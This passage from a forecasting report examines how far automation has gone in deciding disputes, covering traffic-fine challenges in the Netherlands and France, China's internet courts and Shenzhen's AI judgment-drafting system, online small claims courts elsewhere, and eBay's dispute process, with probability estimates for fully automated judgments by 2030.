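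The pressure may also ease without any software. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed a rule that cuts the fee the state pays these firms when they win to a quarter of the old amount. If the lower fee leads to fewer appeals, the case for automating them would weaken, so forecasters should track the fee as well as the backlog.

In France, people also handle challenges to automated fines. A circular from the Ministère de la Justice gives the Rennes prosecutor's office the central role in the automated system, while prosecutors elsewhere pursue drivers whose challenges are admissible. An official under the Rennes prosecutor handles incoming challenges.

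### Cameras that look inside the car

Newer cameras use image recognition to spot drivers holding a phone. The first Dutch ones, known as *focusflitsers*, began operating in mid-2025. Fines for holding a phone rose by half, from 165,408 in 2024 to 248,020 in 2025, but the 2025 total was about a quarter higher than the 198,841 fines in 2023. The CJIB's total does not separate cases caught by cameras from those caught by police officers.

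These photographs are processed like speeding photographs, and an officer checks each one by hand. New South Wales in Australia, which introduced phone-detection cameras in 2019 and later extended them to seat belts, also has a person review the images that the software flags. The check matters more here than for speeding, because a speed reading is a number, whereas a dark object in someone's hand might be a wallet. The software still decides some cases alone, because nobody looks closely at the pictures it rejects. When it wrongly rejects a picture, the offender goes unpunished and doesn't complain.

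In France, ANTAI has begun building neural networks to help officers interpret the hardest radar photographs. This is decision support for identifying vehicles, not for assessing drivers' excuses.

### American red-light cameras

Fully developed camera schemes can also disappear. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, counts the US communities with red-light cameras. The number grew from a few dozen around 2000 to more than 500 in 2012, then fell below 400 about ten years later. That is a net loss of more than a fifth, and the share that stopped must be even larger because some places were still starting programmes.

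Several American cities and states ended their traffic camera programs even though the cameras still worked. Houston voters rejected them in a 2010 referendum. Los Angeles ended its program in 2011, when the courts were doing little to make people pay the fines. New Jersey let its pilot lapse at the end of 2014. Texas banned the cameras statewide in 2019 but let cities keep using them until existing contracts expired. Missouri's supreme court struck down several local programs in 2015, partly because they presumed that a vehicle's owner had been driving. The same presumption makes the Dutch system efficient.

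In 2014 a Florida appeal court ruled that the city of Hollywood had let its camera contractor do too much of the screening of photographs, and several cities suspended their programmes. In 2018 the state supreme court accepted a similar arrangement in Aventura, where the contractor sorted the images under written guidelines and a police officer made the final decision. A scheme's survival can therefore depend on a formal human check, even if that check changes few outcomes.

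Over the same period more American communities adopted speed cameras, so they were not abandoning automated enforcement in general. A government that depends on a large income from fines is less likely to switch off its cameras than a city whose fines go unpaid. Dutch fines have risen by more than 220% since 1994, while inflation was about 70%, partly to cover budget shortfalls. Parliament called for lower fines, but the call failed because of the cost. DSP-groep puts the initial value of the 2025 fines at about €930 million.

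### Fines as a reference class

The record supports forecasts that automated issuing of fines will spread quickly. France tested its new urban cameras for about two years without fining anyone, then began issuing notices in January 2024. Its reserved-lane cameras followed a similar schedule, with trials in 2022 and the first fines in June 2024. A trial without fines is therefore a good sign that fines will follow in about two years. Politics can still disrupt that schedule. ANTAI planned to start enforcing low-emission zones by camera in 2026 while parliament was debating whether to keep the zones.

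Automation has moved much more slowly for challenges to fines. By 2025 the Dutch system had run for 35 years and the French one, which began in 2003, for 22. According to official accounts, people still answer drivers' challenges in both. A common rule for estimating the chance of an event that has not yet happened adds one to the number of events and two to the number of trials. Counting each of the 57 years as a trial gives 1 in 59, or about 1.7% a year. For a single large national system, that is roughly a 7% chance over the four years from 2027 to 2030.

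That number is probably too low for the fines question. Software that can read a driver's letter and write a reasoned reply has existed for only the last few of those 57 years. The question also covers every public authority in the OECD, including thousands of town and city parking offices. Many of them answer challenges by letter and don't publish whether a person or software writes the replies, so the lack of a well-known example is weak evidence that there is none. The threshold of 1,000 rejections is not a major obstacle, since the CVOM upholds more fines than that on an average working day, so one authority willing to send rejections without an official's signature would be enough.

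## Read the record of China's internet courts

China's three internet courts hold nearly all their hearings by video, but human judges decide the cases. Software that drafts judgments is used mainly in ordinary courts, where a judge signs the result.

### An online court still has judges

Hangzhou opened the world's first internet court in August 2017, and Beijing and Guangzhou followed in 2018. That year the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, gave them 11 kinds of dispute that would otherwise have gone to the basic courts of the same city. These included disputes over online purchases, online services, loans agreed online, copyright and domain names, according to a state television report (Zhang 2025, *最高人民法院:调整完善互联网法院案件管辖范围*).

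Suppose a woman in Hangzhou buys a coat through a shopping platform, the seller sends a different one, and the platform's complaints process doesn't resolve the dispute. She files a claim on the court's website, and the court sends the papers to the seller electronically. Both sides submit evidence online, attend the hearing by video, and receive the judge's ruling online. Because the software carries documents and the judge decides the case, this court is below even the lowest rung of the ladder of automation.

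China's three internet courts handled 70,635 cases in 2023, according to *How China leverages technology to empower the judiciary in the digital age*, a feature by CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel. Claimants filed 98.05% of cases online, judges held 99.71% of hearings remotely, and the rate of electronic delivery for court papers was 88.18%. CGTN also cites official data in which these courts had fewer reversals, higher satisfaction and shorter proceedings than traditional courts. That is weak evidence for the online format, because disputes that already have a written record on a platform are probably easier to decide than most.

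The internet courts also handle a small share of China's cases. *AI-related court cases surge in Beijing* (Cao, 2025) reports that the Beijing court concluded more than 245,000 cases in its first seven years, or about 35,000 a year. All Chinese courts together accepted 37.486 million cases in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court's annual report to the national legislature, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). The internet courts' 2023 total is about 0.2% of that. The years do not match, but the share is also about 0.2% of the roughly 33.8 million cases in 2024 implied by the top court's growth rate of 10.8%. Because the national total includes criminal cases and the enforcement of earlier judgments, a narrower comparison is with the 21.7 million cases that courts heard for the first time in 2025, which gives a share of about 0.3%.

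### Loan disputes leave the internet courts

On 1 November 2025 the Supreme People's Court moved much of the routine work out of the internet courts so that they could concentrate on new and complex cases closely tied to the digital economy, according to China Daily's *New regulation adjusts jurisdiction of internet courts* (2025). The internet courts gained disputes over data, personal information and privacy, virtual property, and unfair competition online. They kept online shopping and service contracts, domain names and public-interest suits brought by prosecutors. Ordinary courts took over online loan cases, along with many copyright cases, claims over defective products and traditional disputes such as online defamation.

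The parties to these loans both signed them and carried them out online, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction*. Such loans leave a digital record of nearly everything a court needs to know, so disputes over them would be natural candidates for automated judgment. If the Supreme People's Court had wanted the internet courts to test automated judgment, it would probably have let them keep these cases.

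The change also makes the internet courts' case counts hard to compare across years. If these courts report fewer cases for 2026 than for 2023, the new rules could explain the fall without any change in how judges work. For forecasting routine debt cases, the ordinary courts are a better source. They concluded about 4.79 million first-instance loan cases in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 and more than twice the number of sales disputes, the next largest group.

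### Judgments that software drafts

*AI technologies integrate into Chinese people's daily lives at an accelerating pace* (Leng, 2025) describes a Hangzhou judge who reads the case file and an analysis organised by software, then opens a video hearing and reaches a verdict twenty minutes later. A language model drafts the judgment, and the judge reviews it, signs it and emails it to the parties. The article appeared in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, as an illustration of progress. It describes a case that went smoothly and doesn't show how long a typical case takes.

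CGTN gives a more specific example from Kunshan, a city near Shanghai. Judge Zhao Yating was hearing a dispute over whether a property management company had met its duty to keep people safe. The software sorted the files and listed the legal questions. After the hearing, Zhao generated more than 70% of the draft judgment with one click. Zhao said the language needed work but "the reasoning and outcome are highly satisfactory". The word "outcome" suggests the draft already stated who should win.

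Hainan's high court has a system that extracts the key facts of a case, draws on earlier rulings and helps write the judgment. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China* describes it among the tools for criminal justice, so its results may not carry over to small civil claims. In Suzhou, about 655 judges used a "judicial assistant" on 132,000 cases, apparently over 13 months, according to China Daily's *IT enhances accuracy, convenience in Chinese courts* (2025). That is roughly 200 cases per judge.

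### The Shenzhen system

Shenzhen has gone furthest, and outside researchers have studied its system. The city's Intermediate People's Court began building it with an AI company in 2023 and assigned 11 judges to the project full time, according to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an interview with Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong. The system went live on 28 June 2024. Its developers further trained a general Chinese language model on statutes, published judgments, legal scholarship and answers to judges' questions.

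It does three main things. It reads the claim, the defence and the evidence, then summarises the facts and identifies what the parties disagree about. It suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing, which the court considers most useful for less experienced judges. It also writes the legal reasoning in the judgment.

That last function starts only after a judge has reached a preliminary decision. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) reports that the model then writes reasons for the decision, and the judge revises them into the final judgment. Under the definitions used for forecasting, Shenzhen sits between decision support and a drafted decision, because the software writes much of the text but the judge has already decided who wins.

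The city's courts had used the system in 95% of their civil, commercial and administrative cases, according to Newsgd, a Guangdong news site. That figure may include any case in which the software helped with one of the system's 85 steps, such as case filing or hearings, so it doesn't measure how many judgments a model drafted. A judge named Fu described a use that had little to do with drafting, in which the system spotted inconsistencies between loan agreements and interest rates and prompted further questions at the hearing.

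Liu told Yicai that judges who handle only small loans have shown little interest in the system. Their cases seldom need complicated reasoning, so a tool that writes reasons saves them little work. Some judges also found it weak on the most complex disputes, though others who hear company cases disagreed. In Shenzhen, the simplest cases gave judges the least reason to use a language model, which is some evidence against forecasts that such models will take over those cases first.

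### How much faster, and by whose count

| Court | Reported gain | Source of the figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hainan | Judgments in over 50% less time, written judgments in 70% less, procedural papers in up to 90% less | Blavatnik School of Government, which names no evaluator | Before the system |
| Suzhou | Time for file review and drafting down about 50% in most cases | Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, as China Daily reports | No baseline given |
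| Shenzhen | 744 cases per judge in 2025 | The court itself, as Zheng reports | 495 in 2024 |

The Hainan figures are the hardest to use because it is unclear how producing a judgment differs from writing one. The Suzhou figure comes from a research institute, but halving drafting time does not mean cases finish twice as fast.

Shenzhen's claim is the best known. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports the court's social media announcement that each judge had handled an average of 744 cases, 249 more than the year before. These figures measure caseload rather than speed. The comparison with 2024 is also awkward because judges already had the system for half of that year.

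*Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (China Daily, 2025) reported that soon after the launch judges were handling 49 cases a month, up from 33 a year earlier. Six months at each pace comes to 492 cases, almost exactly the 495 that the court's figures imply for 2024. If 2024 was split this way, judges were handling about 396 cases a year before the system, and the rise to 744 was closer to 90% than 50%. But the article also gave an average of nearly 600 cases a year, and from that baseline the rise is only about a quarter.

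None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the software. Cases per judge go up when people file more lawsuits or when a court has fewer judges, and first-instance cases rose by 10.1% across China in 2025. That year, courts also began registering cases before trying mediation, whereas they used to mediate first and register only the disputes that remained unsettled. The Supreme People's Court removes successfully mediated cases from both years when it compares them. If Shenzhen did not do the same, some of its extra 249 cases may be disputes that mediators settled.

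The court also pointed out that its judges handled 261 more cases than the Guangdong average, which works out at 483. To isolate the software's effect, we would need to know how much the workload per judge grew in Guangdong's other courts over the same period. That comparison still wouldn't measure the quality of the judgments. Appeal rates fell by 2.4 percentage points nationally in 2025, but the Shenzhen system can't have contributed much to a national change.

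### From one city to dozens

Zheng reports that courts in dozens more cities will receive the system. In September 2026, 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统*, a report from a Guizhou broadcaster, stated that the system was still on trial in 23 courts in 11 provinces, with a wider pilot and then national use to follow. Yicai had given the same number of courts in June, so the trial apparently did not grow over the summer.

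Liu expects the spread to be expensive. Many Shenzhen judges resisted at first because they had to learn a new way of working, but most changed their minds after trying it. Courts in some central and western cities have lighter caseloads and fewer electronic files, so the computing cost may not be worth it there. One court vice-president worried that judges who are good with AI would pull further ahead of their colleagues.

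However, the Supreme People's Court is moving every court onto a single case-handling platform that already includes the Shenzhen functions, so other courts would not need to develop their own systems once the pilot ends. Zhu (2026) notes in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report*, a commentary on the court's annual report, that the report has a new, separate section on digital courts. National use could therefore come quickly once Beijing approves it, even if the pilot looks slow until then.

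Official deadlines are a poor guide to when courts will automate adjudication. *AI assistance to boost efficiency of judicial sector* (Cao, 2022) reports that a December 2022 guideline aimed for a competent AI system to support the courts by 2025 and a better one by 2030. The Blavatnik School describes the first target as all courts using AI for services and management by the end of 2025. A court could probably meet that target with a transcription program, without automating any decisions.

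### The limit on what AI may do

The same guideline, the *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of AI in Judicial Fields*, bars AI from deciding a case in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use AI output only as a reference, and they remain responsible for the ruling.

The top court has often repeated this. In September 2025 one of its judges, Liu Guixiang, said that humans must make final decisions and warned of bias, opacity and privacy leaks (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*). On 9 March 2026 its president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, which Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) called a red line.

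The Supreme People's Court is drafting more detailed rules. On 20 November 2026 it announced that it had consulted legislators, lawyers, academics and ministries on draft opinions about AI-assisted adjudication. According to the court's *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), the participants agreed that judges must lead, that courts must never pursue efficiency alone, and that nobody should rush ahead for publicity or to be first. One official wanted a separate chapter of prohibited uses. Another participant asked for wording that would leave room for future applications, the only hint of loosening in the court's account.

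Given four years of consistent statements and a new draft that keeps the same principle, a reasonable estimate would be a 2% or 3% chance that China lets software issue judgments in contested cases without a judge's approval by the end of 2030. This would not resolve the small claims question, which excludes China.

### What the signature is worth

Under the rule as written, a judge considers every case and the software saves typing, but in practice the judge may sign whatever the model produces.

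The best evidence that the rule works comes from Liu's research, because the judges he studied decided before the model wrote anything. He visited about 20 judges and developers between July and November 2024 and has stayed in touch with them since. Chinese judges are also responsible for the quality of their decisions for life, so signing a bad draft is a personal risk. Liu expects the pattern to last at least ten years, partly because he thinks models cannot weigh complicated evidence, but the technology is changing fast. His other reason is that the law makes a human responsible, which better models would not change.

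As a further check, court presidents and division heads reviewed 14.16 million cases in 2025, equal to almost two-fifths of all cases Chinese courts concluded. It is unclear how closely anyone can read at that volume, and a second signature adds little if the reviewer relies on the same draft.

The argument that signing becomes a formality starts from the workload. At 250 working days of eight hours, a judge with 495 cases a year has about four hours for each, and a judge with 744 has about two hours and 40 minutes. That time has to cover reading the file, holding the hearing, deciding the case and writing the judgment. This is still far more than the few seconds a Dutch officer may spend on a speeding photograph, so the Shenzhen average is not evidence that judges sign blindly. But the time varies between cases, and a judge who spends three days on a company dispute has to make it up elsewhere,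 most likely on cases that look routine.

Yicai reports that some people inside the courts have the same concern. They fear that as software drafts judgments and suggests rulings, "assisting" will come to include influencing the decision itself. Liu worries about a different problem, which he and other researchers call the "echo of bias", in which a judge forms a first impression, the model returns a well-organised argument for it, and the judge becomes more confident without having tested it. Judges sometimes discover flaws in their reasoning by writing it out themselves. Liu stresses that there is not yet enough evidence for this effect. Experiments on how people defer to machine drafts could help to test it.

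On balance, the evidence suggests that judges were still deciding cases in 2024. It is weaker for today, because Liu visited when judges were new to the system and handling about 49 cases a month, and by 2025 the average was 62. In Kunshan, Zhao also seems to have received a draft that included the result, which is another reason for doubt.

Small-loan cases complicate both views. Judges mostly don't use the model in these cases, so if their signatures are a formality, the cause is the volume of near-identical cases. Courts could then automate these cases with little visible change.

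Published judgments don't show how far the judge changed the draft. Courts put 10.98 million judgments online in 2025, up from about 5 million in 2023 but well below the 19.2 million of 2020. Liu wants courts to publish all of them, but readers would still see only the final text. The Supreme People's Court is well placed to measure those changes, because its new platform already collects trial data from across the country in real time.

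## Measure how far small claims courts outside China have gone

Many courts outside China let people bring small claims online, and a few use software to draft orders. Nobody has documented a court that issues judgments in contested small claims without a person deciding the case. The table places the main systems on the ladder of automation. "Below the ladder" means software presents set questions and transmits documents, while a judge or tribunal member makes every decision.

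| Court | What the software does | Level | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, Civil Resolution Tribunal | Guides claimants, carries documents | Below the ladder | Small claims since June 2017 |
| England and Wales, online money claims | Takes claims and defences online | Below the ladder | Pilot from August 2017 |
| Germany, online civil procedure | Turns answers to a questionnaire into a claim | Below the ladder | Trial from April 2026 |
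| Singapore, Small Claims Tribunals | Summarises each side's case | Decision support | In use by 2026 |
| Quebec, Superior Court | Edits, translates, finds provisions | Decision support | December 2025 to March 2026 |
| Los Angeles, civil division | Helps draft provisional rulings | Drafted decision, in testing | From February 2026 |
| Kazakhstan, routine matters | Drafts orders nobody contests | Drafted decision | Probably by 2024 |

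Only the first four rows concern small claims. The others show how much help judges in ordinary courts will accept, which matters because a court would probably try a drafting tool before it let software decide cases alone.

### Online claims with human judges

In Frankfurt, a passenger whose airline refuses to compensate her for a long delay can now sue through a website. She answers one question at a time, and the site helps her find the right court and writes the claim from her answers. She files it with an electronic identity card and a court mailbox account, and the court notifies the airline by post. The judge can skip the hearing or hold it by video, and can send out the judgment instead of announcing it in court.

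Germany's trial of online civil proceedings is small. According to BMJV's *Zivilgerichtliches Online-Verfahren* (2026), the federal justice ministry's guide, it covers only payment claims of up to €10,000 from people who are not suing as a business. Court fees run from €80 to €566, a third less than in an ordinary lawsuit. Eighteen of the country's more than 600 local courts take part, in ten states, and five of the 18 do so only for flight claims. BRAK's *Start der Erprobung des zivilgerichtlichen Online-Verfahrens* (2026), a circular from the federal bar, dates the law to 22 December 2025 and the first claims to 15 April 2026.

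The ministry will evaluate the procedure after two, four and eight years, with the first evaluation due in 2028 and the second in 2030, and will use the results in any decision to extend it nationwide. The government is unlikely to let software decide contested claims by 2030, given that it plans to spend two years finding out whether an online procedure with human judges works. The ministry does want courts to receive claims as structured data that a computer can process, instead of as PDFs, which would make automation easier. Spoenle (2026), writing about AI assistants in German courts, calls the idea of a machine taking over a judge's role "highly questionable" under the constitution.

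England's online service for money claims started earlier, as a pilot in August 2017, and people still manage and decide the cases. In *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Briggs said the civil courts get some help from digitisation and "almost none from AI", though he expected that to change soon. Every judge has had access to a private AI tool on a work laptop since 2025, and one tax judge disclosed that year that he or she had used AI to help produce a decision.

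Parliament created the Online Procedure Rule Committee to write rules for online proceedings in England and Wales. According to its *Minutes of meeting on 27 April 2026* (2026), members changed "resolved by digital means" in a draft rule to "resolved using digital means" so that nobody would think technology, rather than judges, resolves disputes.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal is the most thoroughly online of these bodies. It has handled small claims of up to C$5,000 since June 2017. A rule-based questionnaire explains the law to the claimant and offers template letters, doing much of what a lawyer or clerk might otherwise do at the start of a case. The parties then try to settle, sometimes with a case manager's help. A tribunal member, not software, decides whatever remains, and the decision is enforceable like a court order.

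Singapore has introduced a large language model tool in small claims that, according to Singapore Courts, summarises each side's case, including the evidence and the issues in dispute. The summaries are for the parties, who represent themselves, so the tool helps them prepare and doesn't recommend an outcome.

### Judges test writing tools

Quebec's Superior Court, which hears larger civil cases as well as family and criminal ones, ran one of the best-documented AI pilots. For 98 days, 22 volunteer judges used nine AI assistants to revise text, translate and look up provisions. The court did not allow them to use the tools to draft judgments or interpret the law. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports 893 sessions, about three per judge per week, and more than half of them used the writing assistant.

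Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 89% wanted to keep the tools, but only 63% recommended a broader rollout. No judge reported that AI had influenced a decision, but this is weak evidence because the judges were volunteers and people often don't notice such influence. The court also found an invented reference in the citation assistant's answers, and it had to retest everything when a Microsoft update changed how the assistants behaved. A court that relied on such a model for judgments would also have to retest it after such updates, and litigants would have to wait.

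Los Angeles allows more. Its Superior Court signed a contract worth about $314,000 with Learned Hand, whose tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and began testing the tool in February 2026. According to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, six civil judges and their research attorneys use it mainly to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, which are provisional decisions that the parties see before the hearing.

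A spokesperson said the tests use motions that judges have already decided and that the court is "several months, if not years" from putting such a tool into service. The judge's own ruling is a sensible benchmark, and a published comparison would be valuable evidence. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias but has published no results. The contract also allows tests on live cases, and court policy requires disclosure only when AI has written a whole document, so a litigant might never learn that the tool drafted most of a ruling.

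Neighbouring Riverside County pays $10,000 for its own trial of the tool. Seven attorneys have access to it, mostly for research memos, and the court says it doesn't use it for tentative rulings.

One Los Angeles judge, discussing the possible use of such tools on prisoners' petitions, worried that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". Shenzhen's system reduces this risk because the judge decides first, whereas a ruling drafted before the judge decides could influence the decision.

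### Kazakhstan's 665,000 cases and materials

Kazakhstan reports a far larger number than any of these courts. Its chief justice, Aslambek Mergaliyev, told the president that automation had processed 665,000 of two million cases and materials in 2024, according to Orda.kz's *Supreme Court Chair Meets with President Toqayev*. If "processed" meant "decided", software would have decided a third of them.

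The 665,000 "materials" are probably mostly decisions drafted by a robot in matters that nobody disputes, which makes them closer to Estonian payment orders than to a dispute over a deposit. An article published by the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, explains that the robot prepares draft decisions where Kazakh law leaves the judge little discretion. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Kazakhstan's AI integration in criminal justice* (2026) gives child support recovery and travel restrictions as examples, describes these matters as uncontested and notes a further review before signing. However, none of these sources ties the number to the robot, and "materials" may include applications and clerical steps that never needed a judgment.

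Mergaliyev also reported that 98.9% of local court decisions had been upheld. That figure is little evidence of the quality of the robot's drafts, since people seldom appeal orders they never contested.

Kazakh judges also have a separate AI assistant that organises claims, searches case law and predicts outcomes from similar decisions. Silk Way TV's *Judge's digital assistant rollout nears completion in Kazakhstan* quotes a court official as saying it "does not replace the judge". The assistant is decision support, although a predicted outcome can influence a judge more than a summary would.

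### The count of automated contested judgments

As of early December 2026, no court in the OECD or elsewhere is known to issue judgments in contested small claims without a person deciding.

Abu Dhabi comes closest to automated adjudication. Its judicial department says that several judicial and notary services already run without human intervention, according to The Law Reporters' *ADID Expands AI Integration to Automate Key Judicial procedures, Notary Services*. The examples include processing requests to prosecutors, but none is a contested judgment. In July 2026 the emirate announced what it called the world's first fully integrated AI judicial platform, due to launch in September. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi to launch world's first AI judicial platform in September 2026* (2026) describes the platform as operating "under full human supervision and validation", and LexisNexis' *UAE launch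 of world first fully integrated AI-powered judicial platform* (2026) reports that people will oversee final judgments.

Some American cases raise the opposite problem, in which a person formally decides but may not have done the work. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that a federal court found the accused judge was protected by judicial immunity. The US Senate has investigated two federal judges over AI-drafted decisions with serious factual errors. None of these rulings would count, because the rules still required a judge to issue them.

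The Law Gazette reports that the claimant in one English small business dispute used an AI tool to prepare and issue the claim and to answer a counterclaim. A court decided the case after a three-hour hearing with barristers on both sides.

No international body appears to keep a register of automated courts, so the count of zero relies on reports from governments and journalists. There are good reasons to trust it for OECD countries. Abu Dhabi's announcement suggests that governments advertise even assistants as world firsts, so a government that had replaced its small claims judges would probably announce it. Such a change would also normally need a public law, as Latvia's payment orders did. The count is less reliable for small local pilots and for courts that publish little, especially in languages the international press rarely covers. A reasonable estimate is a 97% chance that no court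 in an OECD country has issued 100 such judgments, and about a 90% chance that no court anywhere has officially begun to issue them. These estimates don't cover judges who sign drafts without reading them.

With no cases so far, the forecast depends heavily on the year the count starts. Under the rule applied earlier to traffic fines, the four years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 give a 1 in 6 chance each year, or about a 52% chance of a first case between 2027 and 2030. The ten years since British Columbia and England put small claims online give a 1 in 12 chance each year, or about 29% over the same period. With so few years to count, both estimates mostly reflect the rule's starting assumption that an untried event is as likely as not. The speed at which courts adopted earlier technology is better evidence.

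### How long courts took to go online

Briggs proposed an online court for England in 2016 and urged the government to set up a committee to write its rules in advance. The courts launched each digital service under a temporary "pilot" rule, which he now treats as a warning. The table gives the running total of the four services he lists.

| Year | New pilot rule | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Electronic filing in specialist London courts | 1 |
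| 2017 | Online money claims | 2 |
| 2021 | Online damages claims brought by lawyers | 3 |
| 2026 | Public access to court documents | 4 |

The 2015 pilot rule stayed in force for almost ten years, so a forecaster can't assume that something called a pilot is small or will end soon.

The committee took even longer. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2022, the committee launched in 2023 and regulations defined its powers in 2025. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs it. In his April 2025 speech, *The Digital Justice System*, he said he expected the first rules that summer. The committee approved a draft in April 2026, but on 20 May Briggs noted that it had still not issued any rules, ten years after his report. Vos's forecast was therefore at least eight months too optimistic, even though everyone supported the step and it left human judges in place.

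In American state courts, online dispute resolution usually means that the parties negotiate on a website, sometimes with a mediator, before a judge considers the case. Courts began trying it in the mid-2010s. By the end of 2019, several dozen of the thousands of state and local courts offered it, in about a dozen states. This indicates that at most a few percent of courts had adopted the voluntary tool after about five years, though the count is too rough to calculate a yearly growth rate.

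AI tools that judges and staff can buy and use without changing how cases are brought or decided have spread faster. Of the 51 California courts that answered CalMatters' records requests, about a dozen use products from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. Kazakhstan's central court administration had nearly finished rolling out its AI assistant nationally after using it for a year and a half.

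Germany took less than four months from publishing its law to accepting the first claims, partly because the ministry had been testing an online form for flight claims since March 2025. In England, a law went four years without any rules being made under it. A law passed in 2028 could therefore still lead to small claims judgments by the end of 2030, but a country that moved at the English pace would miss that deadline.

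### Vos's argument from cost

The best-known prediction of faster change comes from Vos himself. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), a speech to Scottish judges on 30 April 2026, he said it was "now inevitable that basic economics will dictate" that machines inform or direct routine judicial decisions. He expects programs to decide many routine cases as reliably as judges do. Courts would at first use them only with the parties' agreement, which he expects would soon become automatic once people saw how much quicker and cheaper a machine was. His example is personal injury compensation, where the work is largely comparing an injury with past awards.

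Vos estimates that England and Wales have about 15 million civil, family and tribunal disputes a year and 1,800 full-time judges. The estimate is rough, and ombudsmen, mediators and similar services settle most disputes before they reach a court. Briggs says the civil courts ran an annual surplus of about £100 million a decade ago but lost it in the pandemic. He expects AI-written claims to flood the courts and doubts that taxpayers will pay for many more judges. He also thinks that using AI only for tasks such as summaries won't raise productivity nearly enough.

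The prediction is loose, however. "Informed or directed" covers everything from a case summary to an automatic judgment, and Los Angeles may soon satisfy the "informed" part. Legal Futures reports that Vos gave a timeframe of 15 to 20 years when he made the same argument to law teachers that April. That means between 2041 and 2046, so the prediction could be right and the small claims question could still resolve "no".

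Vos also raises serious doubts about his own forecast in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), a lecture he gave in Sydney in August. He argues that AI can "probably never" be the independent and impartial tribunal that European human rights law guarantees, though he acknowledges that some disagree. He says courts should not impose machine-made judgments on people who have not given fully informed consent, because a judge is a citizen's last chance to challenge a decision, including one made by a government computer. Ending the right to a human judge would need legislation, which he expects to take time and cause disagreement. Few countries have built or tested the specialised models that courts would need. He expects change to start slowly and possibly accelerate, and thinks people will quite likely come to accept machine-enabled decisions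 in small disputes.

Requiring consent could slow adoption more than Vos suggests, because either side can refuse. Cheap, fast decisions appeal most to claimants. Debtors often gain from delay and have little reason to agree to a judgment in minutes.

Briggs accepts much of the argument about cost, but he thinks that whether robots replace judges is a "democratic question" for the public, who pay for the courts, rather than for judges. He guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle, but would want a person to decide a case that put their home, liberty or children at risk. If he is right, voters would accept automation in small claims first.

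Other critics object to the goal. Dame Victoria Sharp, then a senior English judge, warned in a 2026 lecture that efficiency targets could outweigh the courts' constitutional role. Rozenberg, in *Intelligence v Independence*, quotes her fear of a "gradual drift" through standardised prompts and summaries to "standardised dispositions", or outcomes. Barnett and Ormerod call it premature to claim that algorithms decide with less bias, and argue that judgments depend too much on context to be left to algorithms. Vos replies that people are biased too, and that checking AI's work deals with its fabrications. The critics give strong reasons for caution, but a government short of money may not act on them.

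Brazil is a useful test of the cost argument because it has perhaps the strongest economic case for automatic judgments. Briggs cites a backlog of about 80 million cases and a study that found judges issued an average of nine decisions per working day, which leaves less than an hour for each. So far, Brazil has used software to help its judges issue more decisions. It has encouraged the use of AI tools, particularly those that the courts provide, and adopted rules for their use in March 2025. A judge who chooses a private tool is personally responsible for the result.

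Vos told the Sydney audience that a judge who receives 1,000 machine recommendations will inevitably end up approving them. Sharp's gradual drift would have the same result, yet the count of automated contested judgments would stay at zero. Brazil's rules offer one way to detect this change, because the court's internal system must record a judge's use of AI even if the judge chooses not to disclose it.

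## Check online platforms and arbitration

An online marketplace can let software decide disputes without a parliament's permission, because buyers agree to its complaints process when they accept its terms, whereas people who go to court may have a constitutional right to a judge. The marketplace usually controls the payment too, so it can carry out its own decision without a court.

Arbitration has less of this freedom. The two sides agree to let a private arbitrator settle their dispute, and courts normally enforce the decision, called an award. If the loser refuses to pay, the winner has to ask a court to enforce the award, and the loser can then object to how the arbitrator reached it.

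| Scheme | Who has to agree | What makes the loser comply | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay's dispute system | Everyone, by accepting the site's terms | eBay and PayPal move the money | More than 60 million a year, as of 2010 |
| EU bodies for disputes over online content | The user chooses, and the platform has to cooperate | Nothing | More than 1,800 |
| EU online dispute platform, 2016 to 2025 | The trader, case by case | Whatever the dispute body could do | About 200 a year |
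| AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association | Both sides | Courts | No awards by March 2026 |

The disputes differ too much for a strict comparison, but the schemes that one side could simply decline got very few cases.

### A cracked phone on eBay

*Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (Rule, 2017) describes how eBay's system handles disputes, such as when a buyer receives a phone with a cracked screen. Colin Rule built the system as eBay's first head of online dispute resolution, from 2003 to 2011.

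On eBay, the buyer picks the problem from a list, and software writes the opening message to the seller, because angry first messages usually led to angry exchanges. The seller answers in their own words and can offer a refund. If they don't agree, either can move the case to the last stage, where eBay or its payment service, PayPal, decides it and returns the money if the buyer wins.

The software can also prevent disputes. A buyer who starts to worry after four days can learn that parcels from that seller take seven days on average. When eBay saw how many people were arguing over return postage, it required sellers to state their return terms in each listing, and disputes about returns fell by almost 30% in the next quarter.

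eBay confirmed that algorithms settled some cases that met specific criteria, according to ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015). The trade site's examples of suitable cases were a payment that never arrived and a parcel without tracking. Like the Swedish benefit system, the software compares a claim with a record, which is harder when the evidence is a photograph of a cracked screen.

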